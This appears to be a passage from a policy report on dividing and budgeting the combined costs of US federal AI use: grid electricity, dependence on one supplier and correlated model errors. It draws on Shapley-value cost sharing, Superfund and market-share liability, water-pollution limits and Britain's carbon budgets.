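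This also suggests that neither GSA nor OMB should own the federal AI totals. GSA has the best information, but it also promotes the discounts that concentrate the business. OMB has the authority, but it has a poor record of keeping up cross-agency work, and like GSA it is pressing for faster adoption. Thompson's overseers were supposed to be both knowledgeable about the people they watched and independent of them. A body like the British committee would come closest to that, with GSA, OMB and a few outsiders as members, the right to demand figures, and the power to make agencies comply or explain. Congress would have to create it, and Congress has been slow to create such bodies even for more concrete problems.

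Until then, OMB could add fields for the amount of use and the underlying model to next year's inventory form and name one official to publish the totals. A later director could undo that with a memo, as OMB did with the data centres, but stopping would at least be awkward once a named official was publishing the totals every year.

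## Dividing the total into shares

An official who publishes the government's totals every year still has to tell each agency its share. For example, three agencies might run AI services on the same part of a grid, with A drawing 10 megawatts, B 20 and C 30. Once their combined load reaches 40 megawatts, the utility must spend $60 million on an upgrade, which the agencies have to pay for. No agency would have triggered the upgrade alone, and neither would A and B together.

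### Four ways to split one bill

The simplest rule is equal shares. If the cost is *c* and there are *n* contributors, each pays *c*/*n*, which is $20 million here.

Under the use rule, each agency pays in proportion to what it draws. Agency *i* pays *c* × *u*ᵢ/*U*, where *u*ᵢ is the amount it draws and *U* is the amount everyone draws together. A therefore pays $10 million, B pays $20 million and C pays $30 million.

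The leaving rule charges each agency the amount by which the total cost would fall if it left. Let *v*(*S*) be the cost that a group of agencies *S* would cause if they were the only ones on the grid, and let *N* be all the agencies. Agency *i* pays *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). If A left, B and C would still draw 50 megawatts, so A pays nothing. If B left, the load would be exactly 40 megawatts, which still requires the upgrade, so B pays nothing. If C left, the load would be 30 megawatts and nobody would need the upgrade, so C pays all $60 million.

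The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a contributor's average effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In each order, the agency that takes the load to 40 megawatts pays for the upgrade:

- A, then B, then C: C pays
- A, then C, then B: C pays
- B, then A, then C: C pays
- B, then C, then A: C pays
- C, then A, then B: A pays
- C, then B, then A: B pays

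C pays in four of the six orders, so its share is $40 million. A and B pay in one each, so they owe $10 million apiece. In symbols, agency *i* owes

φᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and *s* is the number of agencies in that group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds to the cost.

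Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, contributors with the same effect pay the same, a contributor that never changes the cost pays nothing, and a contributor's share of two bills combined is the sum of its shares of each.

The leaving rule lacks the first of these. In the earlier example of a grid that can carry forty identical agencies, it would hold each agency responsible for the whole overload if there were forty-one agencies, and for none of it if there were forty-two. The Shapley value splits the overload evenly in both cases.

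When contributions to a harm simply add up, as carbon emissions roughly do, the use rule, the leaving rule and the Shapley value all assign the same shares. They assign different shares only if there is a threshold or if contributors affect one another.

### What each rule rewards

Agencies will adapt to whichever rule they face, and one of the easiest ways is to change what counts as an agency. Suppose C registers two of its bureaus as separate agencies, with 15 megawatts each, without using any less power.

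| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | C pays if it registers as two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20m | $20m | $20m | $30m |
| Use | $10m | $20m | $30m | $30m |
| Leaving | $0 | $0 | $60m | $0 |
| Shapley value | $10m | $10m | $40m | $30m |

Equal shares reward heavy use, because C pays the same as an agency a third of its size. They also reward merging. If A and B filed as one agency, they would pay $30 million between them instead of $40 million.

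The use rule rewards every megawatt saved, and nobody gains by splitting or merging. A company can cheat by underreporting its use, for example by having a contractor run the AI under the contractor's name. The timing of measurement also matters, because the need for an upgrade depends on the load at the busiest times. Texas has long divided much of the cost of its transmission lines among large customers according to their use at four summer peaks, and some of them shut down when they expect a peak. This is sensible because it relieves the lines, but it also shifts costs onto customers who can't shut down.

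The leaving rule gives the right signal to an agency deciding whether to cut its use, but it does not work for raising money. Once C has registered as two, no single departure would bring the load below 40 megawatts, so nobody pays. The bills are also unstable. If A trimmed its load from 10 megawatts to 9, B's departure would prevent the upgrade, and B's bill would rise from zero to $60 million. C would still owe $60 million, so the utility would collect twice what it spent.

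The Shapley value is steadier but has a similar problem near a threshold. After A trims that one megawatt, A and C together no longer reach 40. A's bill falls from $10 million to zero, C's falls from $40 million to $30 million, and B's triples to $30 million, though B did nothing and the utility still has to build the upgrade. C could afford to pay A to do this. Without A's trim, B could halve its load and save nothing, because it would still bring the total to 40 in one of the six orders.

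Nobody can measure an agency's AI electricity use to within 10 percent, so this is a serious weakness. One remedy is to average the shares over the plausible loads. If A is equally likely to draw 9 or 10 megawatts, the average Shapley shares are $5 million, $20 million and $35 million, which still add up to $60 million.

### Sharing out the risk of a banking crisis

Financial regulators have the same difficulty as an owner of the AI totals, because they worry about the whole system but can only give orders to one bank at a time. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, argued that rules set for the system therefore need a method of allocating its risk to individual banks. They chose the Shapley value, where *v*(*S*) measures how much a group of banks could lose in a severe crisis and a bank's share is what it adds to that on average.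 *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010) points out that the shares add up exactly to the system-wide risk, and that the method easily handles uncertainty about which risk model is right. The averaging over A's two possible loads works for the same reason.

*Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proved that a bank's share of systemic risk grows more than in proportion to its size, other things being equal. A very large bank can cause a crisis nearly by itself, while a small one matters only if others fail too. Similarly, Agency C uses half the electricity but is charged two thirds of the total under the Shapley value. When the harm has a threshold, charging by use can therefore charge the largest contributor too little.

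The Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, even though some are more likely than others. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, a Bank of England working paper by Garratt, Webber and Willison, applies a generalised version to banks whose losses push the system past a critical threshold. For AI deployments, an owner could similarly give more weight to the orders that match agencies' actual procurement plans.

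Regulators have not adopted any of this for setting capital requirements. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, thought models of systemic risk were at too early a stage and chose a scorecard instead. The scorecard covers the largest banks' size, links to other financial firms, work across borders, complexity, and how hard their services would be to replace. A bank's score in each of the five categories is roughly its percentage of the total for all the banks in the sample, and its overall score is the average of the five. A bank with shares of 3%, 2%, 4%, 1% and 2% would score 2.4%. Any bank that scores 1.3% or above must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets. At 2.4%, this bank would be in the next band up and would have to hold an extra 1.5%.

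The scorecard divides the total by use, which it tracks with five measures. Because the scores have relied heavily on year-end figures, some banks shrink certain kinds of business in December and expand again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year. The scores also don't show whether the total is safe, because they measure only each bank's share of it. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, every score would stay the same.

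An AI scorecard would have the same gap, so an owner would have to limit the total separately. But the replaceability category is worth copying, because a score based only on use would not distinguish a drafting chatbot from the Pentagon's deeply embedded Claude.

### Dividing blame when nobody can trace the source

Courts have also had to divide harms, usually with worse information than regulators have. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Her mother had taken it while pregnant, and Sindell developed a tumour as an adult. As many as 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not tell which had made her mother's pills.

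The California Supreme Court ruled for her, four to three. If she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would be liable for a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Suppose 1,000 people each suffer $1 million of harm and one company sold 30% of the drug. It probably caused about 300 of the injuries, or $300 million of harm. Paying 30% of each claim also costs it $300 million, so it pays roughly the right amount even though nobody knows which injuries it caused.

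In 1988 the court ruled that if the companies a claimant sued had 70% of the market, she recovers only 70% of her damages. New York's highest court adopted a rule harsher on companies in 1989. Under it, a company must pay damages in proportion to its national market share even if it can prove that it didn't make a particular claimant's pills. Most courts have refused to extend market-share liability to products that differ from maker to maker, though Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a version of it for lead paint in 2005.

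The rule fits AI only in part. A claimant who was wrongly refused because of one tool knows which agency refused her, and the agency should be able to find out which model it used. Identifying the supplier becomes a problem when records are missing, as they may be for many of the federal uses with no supplier listed. In those cases, a California-style rule would give suppliers a good reason to keep records, since they could use them to show that the model wasn't theirs. But models are less alike than DES pills, and because of the promotional prices, a court would need to measure shares by use instead of sales.

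### Superfund

The 1980 federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites. The current owner of a site, its owners at the time of the dumping, the companies that arranged for disposal and some of those that transported the waste can all be liable, without proof of carelessness. The government can collect the whole cost from any one of them unless that company shows a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Companies that pay too much can then sue the others, and judges divide the cost using whatever fairness factors they think appropriate. Common factors include the amount of waste, how toxic it was, how careful each company had been and whether it cooperated with officials.

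*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) shows how rough an acceptable division can be. Two railways owned part of a site in California where another company had spilled farm chemicals. Their land made up 19% of the site, the company had leased it for 45% of its years in business, and the chemicals that had contaminated it accounted for about two thirds of the pollution that needed cleaning up. The trial judge multiplied 0.19 × 0.45 × 0.67 to get about 6%, then raised the result by half to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9%. By this standard, an estimate of an agency's electricity use from its token bill, with a margin for error, would be reasonable.

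The case also bears on whether suppliers count as contributors. Shell had sold some of the chemicals and knew that small spills were common during delivery. The court held that this did not make Shell liable for arranging disposal, because it was selling a useful product and did not intend anyone to dump the chemicals. A company that sells AI models could make the same defence about the electricity its customers use, though that defence would be weaker if the company also ran the data centre.

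Superfund's main drawback is the cost of legal disputes. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton and Dixon, 1992) found that insurers spent about 88% of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs. The government lets small contributors settle early, and since 2002 the law has generally exempted those who sent a site less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste. An AI scheme would need similar rules so that auditors and lawyers don't spend time disputing the share of a small deployer, such as a commission with forty staff and a chatbot.

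### State climate laws

Vermont and New York each passed a law in 2024 that extends the Superfund idea to climate change. Each state charges fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions worldwide, without having to prove fault, and spends the money on projects such as flood protection. Both laws apply a version of the use rule, but they treat the missing shares differently.

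New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the liable companies divide the full amount among themselves, and each company's share counts only its emissions above the first billion tonnes. In Vermont, the state treasurer estimates what emissions have cost the state. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program*, a company's share of that cost is its emissions divided by those from all fossil fuels extracted or refined in the period, including fuels from companies too small to be liable.

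Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's fossil fuels caused 800 billion tonnes of emissions, of which fifty liable companies account for 400 billion and one of the fifty accounts for 8 billion. Vermont would charge that company 8/800, or 1%, of the state's costs. New York counts only each company's emissions above the first billion tonnes, which total 350 billion for the fifty companies and 7 billion for this one, so the company would pay 2% of $75 billion, or $1.5 billion. New York's liable companies therefore also pay the shares of emitters that aren't liable, while Vermont's taxpayers pay whatever costs the formula doesn't assign to companies.

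Fixing the total to be collected also gives the companies a reason to dispute one another's figures. In New York, if one company persuades the state that its figure is too high, the others' bills rise, and the statute provides for repeated rounds of revised bills. The same incentive might be useful among federal agencies, since each would have a reason to check the others' figures.

An AI scheme could borrow two other provisions from these laws. First, Vermont treats companies under common control as one, which prevents the trick that saved agency C $10 million under the Shapley value. It also counts minority stakes of 10% or more in proportion to their size. Second, both states let a refiner get its bill reduced if the state has already charged another company for extracting the same oil. AI's carbon accounts have the same kind of double counting.

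New York's version is now blocked. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides it. She found very little difference between the law and New York City's earlier claims against oil companies, which an appeals court had rejected (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*). She held that the Clean Air Act bars a state from imposing such liability for emissions from other states, and that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs. A second federal judge ruled against the law in September, and the state is appealing both decisions (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026). The state had barely started working out which companies owed what (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*), so there is no evidence yet on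 whether the formula works in practice.

Challenges to Vermont's law are still pending. The state's lawyers argued in March that the law raises money and protects residents, which are traditional state powers, and that it doesn't regulate emissions (WTOP, *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit*, 2026). The fate of both laws may depend on *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Colorado community's case against oil companies, which the US Supreme Court heard on 5 October. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the case could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open after the hearing. Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, reports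 that a decision may not come until spring and that lawmakers in several other states are still interested in passing similar laws.

The two New York rulings were based on who may charge for worldwide emissions, not on how the state divided the bill. A state that tried to bill AI companies for emissions from data centres around the world would probably face the same obstacle, but the federal government would not face it in dividing its own electricity use among its agencies.

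### Whether suppliers count as contributors

For electricity, the use rule needs the least information of the three rules that depend on what an agency does. An owner could estimate each agency's use from its token bills and standard energy factors, much as New York planned to convert barrels of oil into tonnes of emissions. The leaving rule and the Shapley value also need the grid's capacity and everyone else's load, including private customers'. Forty-one agencies could join in about 3 × 10⁴⁹ orders, but a computer can estimate the Shapley value by averaging the results from a few thousand random orders.

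Deciding whom to count as a contributor is harder. Suppose A, B and C all use one company's model, and none of them could run its AI service without it. If the supplier counts as a fourth contributor, the Shapley shares of the $60 million upgrade become $25 million each for the supplier and C, and $5 million each for A and B. If the cloud company is equally indispensable and counts as a fifth, the supplier, the cloud company and C owe $18 million each, and A and B owe $3 million each. The agencies' combined bill has fallen from $60 million to $24 million, although they use as much electricity as before. Adding the chip maker would reduce it further.

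Drehmann and Tarashev found a version of this problem when they applied Shapley values to banks that lend to one another. Two reasonable measures divided the risk from a loan differently between lender and borrower, so they could give substantially different rankings of the banks' importance. The choice between such measures depends on what the shares are for, so arithmetic alone can't settle it. If the aim is to divide the government's electricity use, it makes more sense to count each megawatt-hour once, at the agency, and give suppliers separate duties. Suppliers would probably pass a charge on to their customers anyway.

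AI agents make the list of contributors harder to keep, because one agency can run three copies of an agent or three thousand, and agents from different organisations may share tools and data. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in future markets of AI agents, every agent should have an identity tied to a verified legal owner, including agents created by other agents. A tamper-proof log would let overseers trace a harm back through the chain of agents, which would stop anyone from gaining by registering as several contributors. The paper also proposes charging agents for the burdens they place on others, such as disproportionate use of computing power. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee because it makes everyone else's searches worse. These fees are close to the leaving rule but avoid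 its main defect, because they are meant to change behaviour and don't have to add up to a set total.

Dependence on a shared supplier is harder to divide into shares than electricity use. In the earlier example, forty agencies use one supplier whose rivals could take on thirty of them, so a failure would strand ten. If one agency gave up AI altogether, a failure would strand nine, so under the leaving rule each of the forty is responsible for one stranded agency, which adds up to forty. But an agency that leaves will more likely move to a rival and take one of the thirty free places. That leaves thirty-nine agencies competing for twenty-nine places, and a failure would still strand ten. An agency's contribution therefore depends on where it would go instead and whether the rivals would expand to make room. The Shapley value, calculated as if leavers gave up AI, gives each agency a share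 of a quarter of a stranded agency. These shares add up to ten, but they don't help any agency decide what to do.

### Why correlated errors resist splitting

Correlated errors are the worst case. In the example of the three benefit programmes, the shared model leaves 5,000 people with nothing, and if any one programme switched to a different model, that number would fall to about 250. Under the leaving rule, each programme is therefore responsible for 4,750 people. The three shares add up to 14,250, nearly three times the number of people actually left with nothing.

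The Shapley value gives each programme about a third of the 5,000, because the three are in identical positions. The shares add up to the total, but they don't correspond to anything. There is no group of 1,667 people whom the first programme left with nothing, since each of the 5,000 ended up with nothing only because all three programmes refused them. A programme can't make up for its third either. Fixing a third of its own mistakes would rescue a third of the 5,000, while changing its model would rescue 95% of them and leave the other two programmes responsible for almost no one.

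The use rule is no better, since a programme's error count is the same whether or not its mistakes overlap with those of other programmes. To account for the overlap, the owner would need results from something like the shared test with made-up claims.

The programmes could more usefully divide the cost of preventing the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose changing models would cost the food programme $2 million, the housing programme $3 million and the disability programme $5 million. The food programme should switch. Since all three would have left the same people with nothing, the other two could each pay a third of the $2 million.

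## Setting budgets and checking new deployments against them

Before dividing the cost of preventing a harm, someone has to decide how much harm to allow. A budget does this in advance by limiting the total and dividing it among the contributors for a set period. The United States has set such limits on pollution in tens of thousands of lakes and rivers. They have worked much better for polluters who need a permit than for those who don't.

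### A pollution budget for a lake

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires states to list the waters that are still too polluted for uses such as fishing and swimming, and to work out how much of each pollutant those waters can take. The Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, calls the answer a total maximum daily load and gives this formula:

total load = sum of allocations to piped sources + sum of allocations to scattered sources + margin of safety

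Piped sources, such as sewage works and factories, have an outlet that an inspector can find, while rain washes pollution off scattered sources such as farm fields and streets. Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might allocate 25 to a sewage works, 15 to a factory and 50 to farms, lawns and natural runoff, and keep 10 as the margin.

The law requires the margin to "take into account any lack of knowledge", as *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* explains. A state can set aside an explicit amount, like the 10 kilograms here, or build cautious assumptions into the calculation. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* adds a fourth term, reserve capacity, for future growth. Without a reserve, a town that needs a new sewage works must first persuade another polluter to discharge less.

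The states and EPA did not use the system until lawsuits pushed them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. State officials later told GAO that 83% of the limits had met their targets for piped sources, but only 20% had met those for scattered sources. GAO estimated that, at past rates of funding and restoration, cleaning up after the scattered sources would take more than 1,000 years, as reported in the Water Environment Federation's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014).

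The gap exists because a factory's allocation goes into its discharge permit, which is illegal to break, while federal law gives nobody the power to enforce a farm's allocation. When Congress extended the Act to scattered sources in 1987, some members called the voluntary approach a starting point, to be revisited if it failed. GAO has since asked Congress to revisit it and asked EPA to issue new rules, but reports that EPA did not agree to do so.

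*Dirty Water* (Brett, 2025) examined whether waters with pollution limits got cleaner. States took 35,550 waters off their lists of polluted waters between 1997 and 2017, but 74% of those came off because the state had approved a limit, whether or not the water was any cleaner. The states recorded only two as having met their standards. In a random sample of 1,993 waters that had come off after getting a limit, Brett found lasting improvement in 59, or 3%. She estimates that fewer than 1% of all waters with limits have improved enough to count as clean. These figures are hard to read as a success, even though the test is coarse, as she acknowledges. It misses any improvement too small to change a water's category, and states may not report every recovery. She also had no comparison group of similar waters without limits, so the limits may have kept some waters from getting dirtier.

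The Chesapeake Bay, which Brett counts as an exception, has improved. EPA had warned the surrounding states that if they failed to control runoff, it would tighten the permits of piped sources, so the states were under some pressure to meet the runoff allocations.

In government AI, the systems that agencies buy by contract and pay for by use are the equivalent of piped pollution sources. The scattered sources are AI features inside ordinary office software, tools that contractors use on government work, and chatbots that staff open on their own. A president can order federal agencies to control these uses, while EPA cannot give such orders to farmers, so the harder task is finding the uses. Whoever is responsible for the total should estimate what these uses contribute and subtract it from the total before allocating the rest.

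The water programme also allows trades that an AI budget should not. A state can let a factory discharge more because farms upstream are expected to discharge less. This loosens an enforceable limit in return for cuts that the farms seldom make in full. One agency should get a larger AI allocation only after another has cut its use.

### Britain's carbon budgets for departments

Britain has tried dividing a national total among government departments. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to limit the country's greenhouse gas emissions in each five-year period. In May 2009 ministers set the first three limits, at 3,018, 2,782 and 2,544 million tonnes. That July they announced a pilot in which each major department would also take responsibility for part of the national emissions limit.

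The UK government's *Climate Change* (2010), published alongside the plans of 18 departments, explains how it chose the shares. Nine departments, including the Treasury and the Foreign Office, were responsible only for emissions from their own buildings and vehicles. The other nine also took a share of emissions from parts of the economy, based mainly on how much their policies could reduce them. The culture department, which covers tourism, got 4% of transport emissions, partly because people drive to days out. The communities department had to lead the effort to cut emissions from homes, although its share of them was 27% and the energy department's was 63%. The government admitted that its method gave only "a broad approximation" of each department's influence, but hoped that the shares would at least make departments work together. It planned to review the system before the second period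 began in 2013.

The pilot ended before the review. A new coalition government took office in May 2010, and that October the Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Government Response to the Second Annual Progress Report* (2010) promised a plan of policies and deadlines for each department. A year later, a committee of MPs criticised ministers for dropping the requirement that departments and local councils budget for their carbon, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on carbon budgets* (2011). The closest thing to an explanation is a comment by Greg Barker, then a minister in the energy department, who told Ross (2011) that he wanted accountability without "unnecessary bureaucratic obstacles" for stretched departments. He was talking about oversight in general, so his comment only hints at why ministers dropped the requirement.

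The replacement was weaker. The National Audit Office's *Carbon Budget Management* (2013) found that the new plan had 124 milestones, mostly tasks such as publishing a report, and that no department was accountable any longer for a sector's total emissions. Of the 72 milestones due by September 2012, the government's quarterly reports covered 37. A board of senior officials set up to oversee the carbon budgets met seven times in three years, and its minutes do not show it holding any department to account for a particular policy.

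The energy department told the auditors that the board had not needed to do more, because forecasts showed Britain meeting the first three budgets comfortably. The recession had caused much of the fall in emissions, so there was room within the total and each share mattered little. The same forecasts showed Britain exceeding the fourth budget by 205 million tonnes, but no department had a particular reason to worry about that, because none had to answer for a sector total.

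The national budgets have lasted much longer than the departmental ones, probably because Parliament put them into law and required an independent committee to report on them. Britain met the first three. The Zemo Partnership's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) says that the country is on track for the fourth and fifth, but the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds a significant gap between the government's plans and its international pledge for 2030. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* (2026) reports that the House of Commons approved a seventh budget in June by a comfortable majority, over Conservative and Reform opposition.

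The early successes make the system look a little better than it was. For power stations and heavy industry, the government counted Britain's fixed share of a European emissions cap instead of their actual emissions, so it could not miss that part of the budget.

The budgets' legal force also mattered, though nobody had been sure how it would. Adair Turner, who chaired the committee, told Ross that there was no point in the government fining itself. But in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled, in cases brought by campaign groups, that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones.

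Government offices beat a much simpler target in the same years. In May 2010 the prime minister told central government to cut its office emissions by 10% within twelve months. The UK government's *Whitehall exceeds PM's 10% carbon target* reports a cut of 13.8% across some 3,000 buildings, with estimated savings of £13 million. The departments controlled the buildings and could read the meters, while the culture department could do little about traffic. A one-year target also picks up the easiest savings. An AI budget is more likely to work if it covers only what an agency buys or runs, and if it rests on a law that a new administration can't quietly drop.

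### Three budgets for AI

Different kinds of combined harm from AI need separate budgets because they add up in different ways. The limits in this table are invented. The owner is the kind of body proposed earlier, with members from GSA and OMB and some outsiders.

| | Electricity | Dependence | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 GWh a year | 25 critical functions resting on any one supplier | 70% of one kind of decision made by any one model |
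| Who sets it | The owner, after asking grid operators | The owner, from rivals' spare capacity | The owner, with the programmes concerned |
| Who reports | GSA, from usage bills | Agencies, naming the supplier behind any reseller | Agencies, plus results of a shared test |
| Trading | Transfers within the year, on a public register | Agencies may swap places | None |
| Who enforces | OMB, by holding up new uses | OMB, by holding up new critical functions | The owner, by ordering fresh reviews |
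| On overrun | A smaller allocation next year | A deadline, and money to build a fallback | Staff decide some cases without the model |

The two million civilian federal employees would use roughly 100 GWh if each sent a few chats and delegated one task to an AI agent every day. At ten agent tasks a day, they would use over seven times as much. The 100 GWh limit would therefore allow ordinary chatbot use but begin to restrict use as agents spread.

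The electricity budget follows Minnesota's version of the water formula. It allocates 70 GWh to agencies, divided according to use, 20 GWh to a reserve that the owner holds for new uses, and 10 GWh to a margin. The margin can absorb late reports and unlisted AI features, but not the uncertainty in energy use per task, for which published estimates differ severalfold. The owner could fix the energy factors at the start of each year, so that an agency's score changes only when its work does, and adjust the limit when better data arrive.

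Each budget should cover one year. Britain set its fourth carbon budget twelve years before the period began. That much notice suits power stations, but the energy that one prompt needs can fall by a factor of 33 in a year. Unused allocations should lapse. British law allows the government to carry a surplus forward, but Murray reports in *'Doubling down on our commitment to net zero'* that ministers chose not to do so after the last budget period, which included the pandemic lockdowns. Similarly, an agency whose project starts late should not be able to carry its allocation forward, because the delay saved nothing.

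An agency that exceeds its budget would have the excess deducted from its next allocation, and could not start new AI uses until it had publicly explained the overrun and produced a plan. Its existing services would continue, because cutting off a benefits office partway through the year would hurt claimants. For Britain, CETEx's *Getting back on track* recommends an annual event in Parliament based on the independent committee's progress report. Congress could hold a similar yearly hearing on the AI totals.

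An annual limit does not protect a local grid, because it does not limit peak use. Used evenly over the year, 100 GWh averages about 11 megawatts, but used over 2,000 office hours it averages 50. The owner would have to give grid operators estimates of peak use by region and let them set local limits.

The dependence budget is based on how many customers a supplier's rivals could absorb. If they could take on 30 critical functions in reasonable time, the ceiling is 25, which leaves a margin of five. A function would count as critical if losing it for more than a few days would seriously hurt people. It would not count towards the ceiling if the agency had tested a fallback within the past year, so an agency could comply without changing suppliers by showing that its staff can do the work another way. If the government had 100 critical functions and only three acceptable suppliers, each with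 a ceiling of 25, at least 25 functions would need a fallback. Few companies would come near the ceiling, since Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the firms with federal AI contracts held only one or two.

A supplier can exceed the ceiling without any agency doing anything, for example when two suppliers merge or a reseller switches to another company's model. Punishing the agencies would make no sense in these cases. They need time and money to change suppliers, so the budget includes a fund for doing so. If moving one function costs $2 million on average, moving all 25 functions from a supplier at its ceiling costs $50 million.

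The ceiling on correlated errors does not have to be strict. In the earlier example of three benefit programmes of equal size, a shared model leaves 5,000 people with nothing. Under a 70% ceiling, two programmes can keep that model and the third must choose another, which cuts the number to about 250 if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Requiring three different models would cut it to about a dozen, but the government would have to buy and maintain another system to help fewer than 240 more people.

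Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, however, so the owner should count two models as one if they fail the same made-up claims in the shared test. If one model came to make 85% of the decisions, staff would take over about one in six of its cases, chosen at random, and decide them without seeing its recommendation until its share was back to 70%. Agencies couldn't trade unused room under this limit, because using a variety of models to sort emails doesn't help people whose benefit claims all go through the same model.

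### Charging a price instead

The owner could instead charge agencies a price for each megawatt-hour and let them decide how much to use. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in 1974. If the regulator knew exactly what it would cost to cut back, a limit and a price could produce the same result. When the regulator is unsure, the better choice depends on two slopes. Let *b* be how fast the harm from one more unit rises as the total grows, *c* how fast the cost of cutting one more unit rises, and σ² the uncertainty about that cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is

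σ² (*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

A price does better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a limit does better when *b* is larger. Suppose the owner sets a price that it expects to hold use to 100 GWh, but AI proves more useful than expected and agencies use 130 GWh. The extra use is acceptable for carbon, where each tonne does about the same harm, because the agencies have paid for that harm and presumably gained more than they paid. But if the grid fails at 110 GWh, the extra use causes a disastrous failure.

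A price on electricity alone would also have to be very high to change anyone's behaviour. At $200 per megawatt-hour, which is more than American businesses typically pay for the power, the charge on an agent task that uses 150 watt-hours would be three cents. Adding a dollar to the task would take a charge of nearly $6,700 per megawatt-hour. Agencies also respond less to prices than companies do, because they can ask Congress for more money and don't keep what they save. Until 2019, Britain charged government departments and large companies for their carbon emissions. The price started at £12 a tonne, which added about half a penny to a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

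A surcharge could supplement the ceiling on dependence. The concentration index squares each supplier's share, so an extra purchase raises the score roughly in proportion to the share the supplier already has. A surcharge set the same way would be four times as high for a supplier with 40% of government use as for one with 10%, which would give agencies some reason to spread their business well before a supplier reached its ceiling.

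Putting a price on correlated errors makes little sense, because when a tool processes a claim, nobody knows whether other programmes will make the same mistake.

The best arrangement for electricity may be to let an agency that has used up its allocation buy more from the margin at a high fixed price. Once the margin was gone, the limit would be absolute.

### The checkpoint

Even with a price or an annual limit in place, an agency can sign a contract that will break next year's budget. The office responsible should therefore compare each new deployment with the running totals before launch. The official who already signs to accept a high-impact tool's risks could make this check, and whoever grants security approval could make it for lower-risk tools.

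Suppose new uses have taken 17 of the 20 GWh reserved for them by July. The benefits office wants an agent to read two million claim files a year, which at 150 watt-hours each would use 0.3 GWh. The agent is approved, leaving 2.7 GWh. Another department wants coding agents for 6,500 developers, which would use about 3.5 GWh a year, 0.8 more than remains. It can enrol fewer developers, choose a smaller model or find an agency with allocation to spare. The checkpoint should count a full year of use, even though the coding agents would use only half of the 3.5 GWh before the year ended. Otherwise nearly any deployment could pass by starting late enough, and the next year would begin with more use committed than the limit allows.

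The office would also look up how many critical functions already depend on the supplier and what share of similar decisions the model already makes. This is quick if the owner keeps the totals current, because the office then has to estimate only its own contribution.

Turner warned Ross that a carbon check on every policy would lose its value if officials had to apply it to policies with no real effect on carbon. For the same reason, small AI uses should skip the checkpoint, but their energy use should still count, with GSA adding it up each quarter from the bills. If uses under 10 MWh didn't count, and each of the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory took 9 MWh, together they would use 32.5 GWh, well over the whole reserve.

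A checkpoint at purchase also misses later growth in use, such as when a deployment moves from chatbots to agents. A deployment should therefore go through the checkpoint again when its use passes, say, one and a half times the approved figure.

Handling requests in the order they arrive would favour agencies that file quickly over those with good reasons. The owner could instead open the reserve four times a year and rank the waiting requests.

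### Fifty years of cumulative-effects review

American environmental law has had something like this checkpoint. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before they approve it. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining in the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider pending proposals together if they will have a combined effect on a region. The Court still let the mining go ahead without a study of the whole region, because no agency had proposed a regional plan.

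In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote this duty into rules for all federal agencies. Agencies had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. The rules stated that harm can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", the same point Odum made about the marshes.

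The reviews had two weaknesses that a budget would fix. First, nobody kept a shared total, so each agency had to compile its own list of other projects. Second, the Act controls only how agencies decide. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency could describe serious combined damage and then approve the project that added to it.

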